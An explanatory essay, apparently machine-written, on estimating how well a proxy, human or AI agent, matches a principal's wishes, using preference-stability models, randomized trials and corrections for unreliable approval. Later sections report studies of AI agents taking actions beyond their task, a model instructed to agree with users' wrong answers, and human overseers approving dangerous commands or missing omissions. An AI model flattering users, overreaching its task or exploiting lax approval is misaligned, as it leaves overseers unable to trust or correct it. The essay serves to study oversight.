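Some studies have found much more stability. For *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 85 people in Granada said whether they would want treatment in six imagined illnesses, and answered again 18 months later. Eighty-six percent did not change their preferences.

Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018) found an even higher figure in the Netherlands. In *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, they followed more than 5,000 people with written advance directives. Every 18 months, they asked those who had been through an event such as an illness or a bereavement whether it had changed their views on the end of life. About 97 or 98 percent said their views were the same or stronger.

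These people were judging whether their views had changed, not answering the original question again. Since people often wrongly remember their old wishes as the same as their present ones, many could have changed their views without knowing it. Van Wijmen and colleagues accept that their method may overstate stability. In the larger of their two groups, between 6 and 10 percent of people altered their directive or wrote a new one in each period, but only 1 or 2 percent said that their views had changed. Some may only have been replacing an old form, because the association that supplied the directives had published new versions.

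The same people can look stable or unstable depending on the question. Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020), in *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, asked 82 frail older people in London to rate the importance of six goals, such as staying independent, from 0 to 4. They also asked which goal mattered most, and repeated both questions after 12 and 24 weeks. Depending on the goal, 61 to 86 percent of people gave stable ratings, if a one-point change counts as stable. But 82 percent changed their minds at least once about which goal mattered most. Someone who rates both independence and comfort a 4 has to choose between them when asked which matters most, and can easily choose differently next time.

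Differences in the patients and in what researchers recorded may also matter. The review *Heterogeneity and changes in preferences for dying at home* found that 20 percent of patients changed their minds about where they wanted to die, but the figure ranged from 2 to 80 percent across ten studies. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, found that 39 studies made 48 measurements of preference, on subjects ranging from particular treatments to spiritual needs.

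A scorer therefore can't take a normal rate of change from this research and apply it to a principal's front door. He needs answers from the same principal to the same kind of question over a similar length of time.

### Using three rounds of answers

Slips and lasting changes could each make answers differ between two rounds, so two rounds aren't enough to tell them apart. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed how to do so with a third round. Lasting changes add up over time, so answers given far apart should agree less than answers given close together, whereas slips reduce agreement by the same amount however long the gap.

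To use the method, the principal rates each of her cards in April, June and September, from −3 (certainly not) to 3 (certainly). The scorer then calculates the correlation between each pair of rounds: r₁₂ for April and June, r₂₃ for June and September, and r₁₃ for April and September.

Reliability is the share of the variation in her ratings that reflects what she really wants. Stability, s, is the correlation between her real wishes at two different times. Under Heise's assumptions,

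r₁₂ = reliability × s₁₂

r₂₃ = reliability × s₂₃

r₁₃ = reliability × s₁₂ × s₂₃.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only reliability on the right:

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃.

Dividing r₁₃ by reliability then gives the stability of her wishes from the first round to the last:

s₁₃ = r₁₃² / (r₁₂ × r₂₃).

Suppose her answers correlate at 0.70 between April and June, 0.70 between June and September, and 0.61 between April and September. Reliability is 0.49 / 0.61, or 0.80, and stability from April to September is 0.61² / 0.49, or 0.76. If her answers had differed only because of slips, the correlation between April and September would also have been 0.70. If they had differed only because of lasting changes, it would have been 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49. The actual correlation of 0.61 lies between these values, so both slips and lasting changes seem to have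 contributed.

Valera's *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* gives an example in which almost all the change in people's relative scores was real. Seventy-four adults took a knowledge test before a course on family planning, just after it, and six months later. The correlation between the first two tests was only 0.59, but Heise's formulas put the test's reliability at 0.98 and the stability of people's knowledge at 0.60. People's rankings changed because some learned more from the course than others.

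A reliability of 0.80 would not be unusual for a principal's wishes. Antoun and Cernat (2026), in *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, used a related method on surveys from seven countries. They estimated an average reliability of about 0.94 for factual questions, such as household size, and about 0.77 for people's ratings of their own health and satisfaction.

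The calculation needs no special software, though R Documentation's *heise* describes a free function that does it. Researchers normally apply it to many people answering one question, but a scorer would apply it to one person answering many. Correlations are also unaffected by any change that applies equally to every card, such as when the principal comes home so tired that every invitation appeals to her two points less than before. The scorer should therefore compare her average ratings too.

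### When the three-round method misleads

Heise assumed that slips are unrelated to people's real wishes and to one another, so the principal must not repeat her earlier ratings from memory. Her answers must also be equally reliable in every round, and her wishes in April can affect her wishes in September only through her wishes in June.

Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, suspect that this last assumption fails for employment during a recession. They used the method on an American survey that questioned the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. People who were out of work in 2008 were probably more likely to be working by 2010 if they had been employed in 2006. Similarly, a principal who starts to dislike travel in June after a dreadful flight may well return to her April view by September.

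Such temporary changes can make the formulas misleading even when the model fits the data well. In *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976) counted the articles that an index of scientific papers listed for each of 240 chemists in each of four years. A four-round version of Heise's model fitted almost perfectly, but it put the reliability of the counts at about 0.64. For that estimate to be right, clerical errors in the index would have had to produce more than a third of the variation in the counts. This was hard to believe, particularly as a second index gave very similar counts for one of the years.

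Hargens and colleagues got more sensible results by assuming that each chemist had a lasting tendency to publish and that output varied around it from year to year. The counts then had a reliability of about 0.94 as a measure of articles published, but only 0.64 as a measure of the underlying tendency. Heise's model had treated real but temporary changes in output as errors.

A principal can have temporary wishes too. During a hectic week in June, she may really want no visitors and say so accurately, although she would have welcomed them in April and will again in September. Heise's formulas treat that answer as a slip. This is fine if the scorer only wants to measure her lasting wishes, but not if he wants to measure what she would have chosen at the time. To check whether the answer was a slip, he could give her reworded copies of the same cards a day later. If she still wants no visitors,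 it probably wasn't.

The estimates can also be imprecise. With 40 cards, the correlation of 0.61 could easily be wrong by 0.1 in either direction. If it were 0.51 and the other two correlations stayed the same, reliability would be 0.96 and stability 0.53. If it were 0.71, stability would be 1.03, which is impossible. Valera also got a stability above 1, from 30 school pupils, and Hout and Hastings got a reliability of 10 for one survey question. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) warns that estimates vary most from sample to sample when stability is low, and that even minor departures from Heise's assumption about change can bias them badly. A scorer would need several hundred cards, or many principals answering the same ones, before relying on the result.

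### Carrying out the proxy's choices at random

Even a precise estimate of stability would not show whether the principal changed her mind on her own or because of what her assistant did. To find out, the scorer has to compare her answers with what they would have been if the assistant had not acted. For small decisions that can wait until September, such as whether to buy a new doormat or subscribe to a magazine, he can do this by carrying out only some of the assistant's choices.

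The principal agrees to the trial in June and seals her answers. When each decision comes up, the assistant records his choice, and a computer then determines at random whether he carries it out or leaves the decision for her return. He shouldn't know the result before he chooses, or he might take more care over the choices he will carry out. Two weeks after she gets back, she answers every card again, on the understanding that she can have either option at no cost. Nobody should tell her before then what he chose in the cases left for her, because his opinion might influence her.

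Suppose the assistant's choice went against her June answer on 60 cards, and he carried out 30 of these choices and withheld the other 30. In September, she has moved to his choice on nine of the 30 he carried out and four of the 30 he withheld. Through slips or changes of mind of her own, then, her answers moved his way about 13 percent of the time without any action on his part. Subtracting this from the 30 percent for the choices he carried out gives an estimate of how much his actions added, about 17 percentage points.

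But 60 cards are too few to interpret the difference. The usual margin of error for a difference between two shares is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cards. Here it is about 20 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 37 points. The assistant's actions may have changed her mind often, or not at all.

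With ten times as many cards and the same shares, she would have changed her answer on 90 of 300 cards in one group and 40 of 300 in the other. The margin would fall to about 6 points, giving a range of 10 to 23, and the scorer could be confident that carrying out the choices changed some of her answers. No household will produce 600 cards in a summer. A company whose AI agents work for thousands of people could collect that many, but its figure would be an average that might not apply to any one user. The company would also need to widen the margin if many of the cards came from the same few people.

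The trial measures the combined effect of everything that follows from carrying out a choice, including habit, experience and any urge the principal has to justify what she now owns. A clear difference would therefore not mean that the proxy had manipulated her. She may have tried the new doormat and found it better, which is a good reason to change her mind.

The trial can also miss influence that builds up over many decisions, as with the AI agent that gave the principal a taste for jazz. Randomizing single decisions works only if carrying out one doesn't affect what she wants in the others. And nobody should randomize large decisions, such as whether to take in a lodger or get a spaniel, so a scorer has to guess about those from the results for small ones, such as which doormat to buy.

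The scorer can check for the opposite effect on the cards where the assistant's choice matched the principal's June answer. If she later rejects that choice more often when he has carried it out than when he hasn't, getting what she asked for may have put her off it.

### What nobody can know about a single decision

Even the trial with 600 cards couldn't show why the principal changed her mind on any particular card. She moved to the assistant's choice on 90 of the 300 cards where he carried it out. Judging by the withheld cards, she would have moved on about 40 of those 300 anyway, so his actions must have caused at least 50 of the 90 changes. They could have caused all 90, if there were also about 40 cards on which she would have moved to his choice only if he had not carried it out. So the chance that his action caused any particular one of the 90 changes is between 56 and 100 percent,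 even ignoring sampling error, and a larger trial of the same kind would not narrow that range.

The front door case doesn't even have a comparison group. The assistant had the door painted green, so nobody can observe what the principal would have wanted in September if it had stayed black. Painting it black again and asking her in October wouldn't help, because by then she would have lived with a green door.

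Other records can still make one explanation more likely. If she wrote "strong preference, I hate bright doors" on the June card, that answer probably wasn't a slip. If she sent her sister a photograph of a green door in early July, before she knew about the painter, she was probably already changing her mind. The assistant deserves some credit for foresight if he wrote at the time that she kept admiring the neighbour's green door and would want one by September. If he says so only after she has approved, his claim is much weaker evidence. Even if he did write it down at the time, he may have made the prediction come true by having the door painted.

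When such evidence is missing, the scorer should record what happened without assigning a cause: "She wanted a black front door when she left in June and a green one when she returned in September. The assistant chose green, which matches only her later wish. The reason for the change is unknown."

He can report how many of the 40 cards fall into each combination. Suppose the assistant matched both of her answers on 25 cards, only the June answer on six, only the September answer on five, and neither on four. He then matched her June answers, given before she left, on 31 cards and her September answers, given on her return, on 30. Her own answers differed on 11 cards, and if she slips on one answer in ten, slips alone would explain about seven of those differences. The four cards on which he went against both answers are the most likely to be real mistakes, so they are the ones to go through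 with him before she next goes away.

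## Correcting approval data when little else exists

Scorers often have approvals for every decision and better evidence for only a few. Suppose the principal has reviewed all 200 of her assistant's decisions and approved 180. A friend drew 40 of the decisions at random over the summer and collected sealed answers on them. The 40 divide like this:

| | She approved | She rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
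| Matched her sealed answer | 27 | 1 | 28 |
| Went against it | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 36 | 4 | 40 |

She approved 27 of the 28 matches, or 96 percent, and 9 of the 12 mismatches, a false approval rate of 75 percent. Because she approves most things whether or not she would have chosen them, her 90 percent approval rate is well above the 70 percent match rate.

### Approval as an imperfect test

Approval data has the same problem as a medical test that sometimes gives healthy people a positive result. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gives a correction. A scorer can use it by treating approval as the positive result and a match as the disease.

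Let a be her overall approval rate, m the match rate, t the share of matches she approves, and f her false approval rate. Every approval is of either a match or a mismatch, so

a = tm + f(1 − m).

Solving for m gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

m = (a − f) / (t − f).

Here it is (0.90 − 0.75) / (0.964 − 0.75), or 70 percent.

In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent, tested positive for HIV. In a separate check, the rapid test had given a false positive for one of 32 people without the virus. Although this error rate is low, the correction cuts the estimate to 2.4 percent. A principal who approves three quarters of mismatches has a much higher false positive rate than the HIV test.

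The correction is meant for decisions without sealed answers, such as those from another summer, and it works only if t and f are the same for those decisions as for the 40 here. It adds nothing for the 40, because the scorer can already see that 28 of them matched.

### When the two approval rates are close

The correction divides by t − f, the gap between how often she approves matches and how often she approves mismatches. The gap here is 21 points, so an error of one point in her overall approval rate moves the corrected match rate by nearly five points. A one-point error in the false approval rate moves it by only about 1.4 points, but that rate comes from just 12 decisions and could easily be wrong by ten points or more. The table shows how the corrected match rate would change if she had approved a different number of the 12 mismatches, with her overall approval rate still at 90 percent.

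| Mismatches approved | False approval rate | Gap | Corrected match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 30 points | 78% |
| 9 of 12 | 75% | 21 points | 70% |
| 10 of 12 | 83% | 13 points | 51% |
| 11 of 12 | 92% | 5 points | −35% |

The last result is impossible. Someone who approves 96 percent of matches and 92 percent of mismatches must approve at least 92 percent overall, so those rates can't be right for a principal who approves 90 percent. If the two rates are equal, as in case C at the start, where she approved 90 percent of both matches and mismatches, the formula divides zero by zero, and we can't estimate the match rate from any number of approvals.

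Edwards and colleagues also give the variance of the corrected rate, which in this notation is

[a(1 − a)/n + t(1 − t)m²/n₁ + f(1 − f)(1 − m)²/n₀] / (t − f)².

If the scorer applies the rates from the 40 decisions to the other 160, n is 160, n₁ is 28 (the matches) and n₀ is 12 (the mismatches). The variance is 0.056, which gives a margin of error of 46 points. The 40 sealed answers alone give a margin of 14 points, so the scorer would get a much more precise estimate by ignoring the approvals.

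### Rejection as stronger evidence

Of the 36 decisions she approved, 27 were matches, so an approved decision has a 75 percent chance of being a match, up from 70 percent before the scorer knew her verdict. Only one of the four decisions she rejected was a match, so a rejection lowers the chance to 25 percent.

The difference comes from how often she gives each verdict to matches and mismatches. She is only 1.3 times as likely to approve a match as a mismatch, so an approval raises the odds of a match from 7:3 to 3:1. She is seven times as likely to reject a mismatch as a match, so a rejection lowers the odds from 7:3 to 1:3.

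The 25 percent is very uncertain because it comes from only four rejections, and its Wilson interval runs from 5 to 70 percent. Rejections are also weaker evidence when a principal blames her proxy for bad luck. In case D at the start, the principal rejected 20 decisions, 14 of which were matches.

If the same proportions hold for all 200 decisions, about 15 of the 20 she rejected and about 45 of the 180 she approved were mismatches. An assistant who learns only from her complaints will therefore miss about three quarters of his mistakes.

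### Adding approvals to a few sealed answers

Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, combines many easily collected labels with a few trusted ones. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement with Validation Samples*, explain it as an average of the easily collected labels plus a correction for their bias. Here those labels are the 200 verdicts, which average 90 percent approval. On the 40 decisions with sealed answers, approval overstated the match rate by 20 points, so the estimated match rate is 90 − 20, or 70 percent.

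The same calculation can be written with a weight, w:

match rate in the 40 + w × (approval rate in the 200 − approval rate in the 40).

The basic method sets w to 1. If the 40 included too many decisions that she liked, her approval rate would be higher in the 40 than in the 200, and the formula would lower the estimate. This adjustment helps only if approval and matching are correlated strongly enough. In this example they aren't, and the margin of error stays at 14 points, the same as with the sealed answers alone.

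The best weight is the covariance of matching and approval divided by the variance of approval. The covariance is the share of decisions that matched and that she approved, minus the share expected if the two were unrelated, which gives 0.675 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.045. The variance of approval is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the best weight is 0.045 / 0.09 = 0.5.

Even with the best weight and unlimited approvals, the variance falls only by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between matching and approval, which is 0.045² / (0.21 × 0.09), or about 11 percent, where 0.21 is the variance of matching. The margin would shrink from 14.2 points to 13.4, which about five more sealed answers would also achieve.

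Prediction-powered inference is still better than the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies both methods for AI models that grade other models' answers, and proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples.

In practice, the scorer has to estimate the best weight from the same few sealed answers, and a poor estimate can leave him worse off than ignoring the approvals. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated when this happens. For normally distributed data, the less reliable labels help only if their correlation with the trusted ones is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of trusted labels. The correlation here is 0.33, which is above the threshold for 40 sealed answers (0.16) but below the threshold for ten (0.35). These thresholds are only a guide, because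 yes-or-no verdicts aren't normally distributed. Still, a scorer with ten sealed answers should probably just report how many matched.

The method also depends on choosing the 40 decisions at random. If the scorer instead uses whichever decisions the principal's June cards happened to cover, he will have many routine decisions, such as phone bills, and no surprising ones, such as spaniels. Her false approval rate for surprises could be quite different, and he could not tell from the data.

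### Reusing error rates the next summer

Suppose the principal goes away again the following year, records no wishes, and approves 80 percent of the assistant's decisions. The scorer has last year's table and must assume that some of it still holds.

He could assume that she still approves 96 percent of matches and 75 percent of mismatches. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives a match rate of (0.80 − 0.75) / 0.214, or 23 percent. Or he could assume that an approved decision still has a 75 percent chance of being a match and a rejected one a 25 percent chance. The match rate is then 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65 percent.

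Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, prove that the two assumptions are incompatible unless the match rate hasn't changed or approval identifies matches perfectly, even though both can be loosely described as "her approval means what it did last year". Dell and Rambachan suggest choosing between them by asking which way causation runs between matching and approval. Whether a decision matched her wishes is settled before she gives her verdict and partly causes it, which favours the first assumption.

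*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports an experiment with an AI judge that varied the share of good answers in the trusted sample. When the first assumption held, the Rogan–Gladen correction was off by less than 0.01 on average, while a method that relied on the second assumption was off by as much as 0.14.

But the first assumption can fail too. The principal may have approved less often because the summer went badly or she was in a worse mood, while the assistant matched her wishes as often as before. The 23 percent also has a very large margin of error. If the scorer can't defend one assumption over the other, he should report both results.

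### Reusing error rates for another proxy

False approval rates can also differ between proxies. Suppose the principal tries an AI agent that matches her wishes 80 percent of the time. She doesn't trust it yet, so she checks its work carefully and approves only 40 percent of its mismatches. If she still approves 96 percent of matches, her overall approval rate is 85 percent. A scorer who corrects that rate using the assistant's error rates will get a match rate of 47 percent and conclude that the agent is much worse than the assistant, when it is better.

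Fiedler (2026) found a reversal like this in real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. AI judges marked two models' answers to exam questions, and in one comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. On biology questions, one judge passed right answers more often than wrong ones by 38 points for one model but only 9 for the other.

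A proxy's manner could produce such differences. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one AI model several sets of instructions. One set required it to put accuracy before agreement, and another required it to agree with users even when they were wrong. On a test that repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer, it ended up right 81.9 percent of the time with the first set, 8.7 percent with the second, and 59.6 percent with no special instructions.

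Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one version. On five-point scales, the accurate version averaged 3.66 for respect, and the most agreeable one averaged 4.47. People also rated the accurate version lower for satisfaction than every other version, and lower for trust than the model without special instructions.

These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The researchers measured accuracy on one task and ratings on another, and questions such as whether a four-day week should be standard have no answer key. People may also have disliked the accurate version's tone. Still, if a blunt agent gets lower ratings than a flattering one for reasons unrelated to accuracy, a scorer can't assume that both have the same false approval rate.

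### Approval before and after an agent acts

A scorer with no sealed answers might hope to take a false approval rate from research on people who supervise AI agents. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analysed data from 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were part of the task, and the other seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

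One group decided on every action. A second decided only on those that an AI model referred to them. A third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. Under these rules, 148 of the actions outside the task went ahead. Participants had approved 133 of them when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

The rules gave little protection because participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then usually said yes. When the agent asked about actions outside the task, they approved 67 percent, compared with 40 percent in the first group and 46 percent in the second. This comparison is rough because the third group saw only the actions that their own rules required the agent to ask about.

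An action can be outside the task and still welcome, so not all of the 133 approvals are false. For example, the agent asked 31 people in the third group about phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and all of them agreed. Another result is closer to a false approval rate. Before the simulated day, participants said whether they would want an agent to do various things automatically, after asking, or never. The agent later asked the third group about 56 actions for which they had answered "never", and they approved 24, or 43 percent. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds, such as learning that the optional extra was travel insurance for only $12.

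All of these approvals came before the action, so none of them is ratification. The study did include something like ratification at the end, when participants saw a list of the actions that had gone ahead and marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Comparing these marks with their first answers would show how often people accept, after the fact, something they had said they never wanted. Yan describes the review but reports no results from it. Even with those results, the scorer would have to allow for the fact that the agent hadn't spent anyone's money or read anyone's messages.

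### Planted mismatches

The scorer can instead measure the principal's false approval rate by adding a few false entries to her list. She agrees to this in June. For example, if she left written instructions to decline all dinners and the assistant declined one, the scorer might list it as accepted. He counts how many of the false entries she approves and tells her which ones were false before she acts on any of them.

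Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar test of people's approval of commands from its coding agent. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one permission request in which a clearly dangerous command replaced the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A principal may tire in the same way over 200 items, so the scorer should spread the false entries through the list.

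Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. The company also reports that users approve 97 percent of requests to run a command but reject 39 percent of the plans its agent proposes, so a false approval rate measured on one kind of item may not apply to another.

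Planted mismatches give a wrong estimate of the false approval rate if they are easier or harder to spot than real ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29 percent of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55 percent when it was off by four. A scorer who plants only obvious mismatches will therefore underestimate the false approval rate. If he estimated the principal's rate at 60 percent instead of 75, the corrected match rate would be 82 percent instead of 70.

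He also can't plant an omission. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system found 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions of information. Similarly, an invitation that the assistant never answered won't appear on the principal's list, so she can't object to it.

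False entries also miss some reasons people approve. The principal can't have grown fond of a sofa by using it if it exists only on the list. Knowing that some entries are false may make her more suspicious of the true ones. Telling her afterwards which entries were false may not undo their effect on her opinions, since people in choice-blindness experiments sometimes adopted opinions that researchers had falsely attributed to them.

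### Free reversals and neutral alternatives

The scorer can also actually offer the free swap described earlier, with someone else paying for the van and making the phone calls, because a principal can easily say she would keep her sofa when the offer is only hypothetical.

Asking her which approved decisions she would swap would help more than collecting any number of extra approvals. Suppose that, among the 40 decisions, she would swap five of the nine mismatches she approved and one of the 27 matches she approved. She then both approves and keeps 26 of the 28 matches and 4 of the 12 mismatches. The gap between the two rates grows from 21 percentage points to 60, and the most that prediction-powered inference could reduce the variance rises from 11 percent to 40 percent.

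These figures are invented, and real offers may work less well. The offers cover only some decisions, because she can't reverse a missed wedding or a repaired boiler. They also measure what she wants on her return, so she will turn down a free blue sofa if she has come to like the grey one. Yan suggested giving users a short time to cancel or undo an AI agent's actions, but did not test the idea. Under that arrangement, a user who forgets to respond looks the same as one who is content.

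A simpler form of blind re-decision is to list the options for each decision in random order, described in the same plain style, and ask which she prefers. This removes her trust in the assistant as a reason for saying yes. Like the full version, it fails when she already knows which option he chose, and it can't help if the list omits the option she would have wanted. The scorer should take the options from the original emails and quotes, because an assistant who supplies them can make his choice look good by listing it next to a poor one.

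A clearer list may also make the principal more confident without making her more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found the agent's errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. Asking her how sure she is won't solve this. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people programmed with an AI agent and were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure.

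Asking the person how much she agrees with each decision may be more useful than asking for a yes or no. The experts in *EduPanel* caught only 44 percent of the planted errors outright, but 77 percent of the time they gave a planted error a lower agreement score than a correct rating.

### Approval with nothing to check it against

Sometimes the scorer has only the 180 approvals. Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible error rates and discarding any that could not have produced the observed total. If the scorer assumes she approves 95 percent of matches, her false approval rate must be below 90 percent, or the match rate would be zero or negative.

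| Assumed false approval rate | Corrected match rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 93% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 85% | 50% |

The scorer should report the whole range he considers plausible and his reasons. A principal who has sent back several purchases and argued with the assistant about others probably has a false approval rate near the top of the table. If the principal instead skimmed the list on her first evening home and said it all looked good, the bottom row is more likely, and the assistant may have gone against her wishes in about 100 of the 200 decisions.
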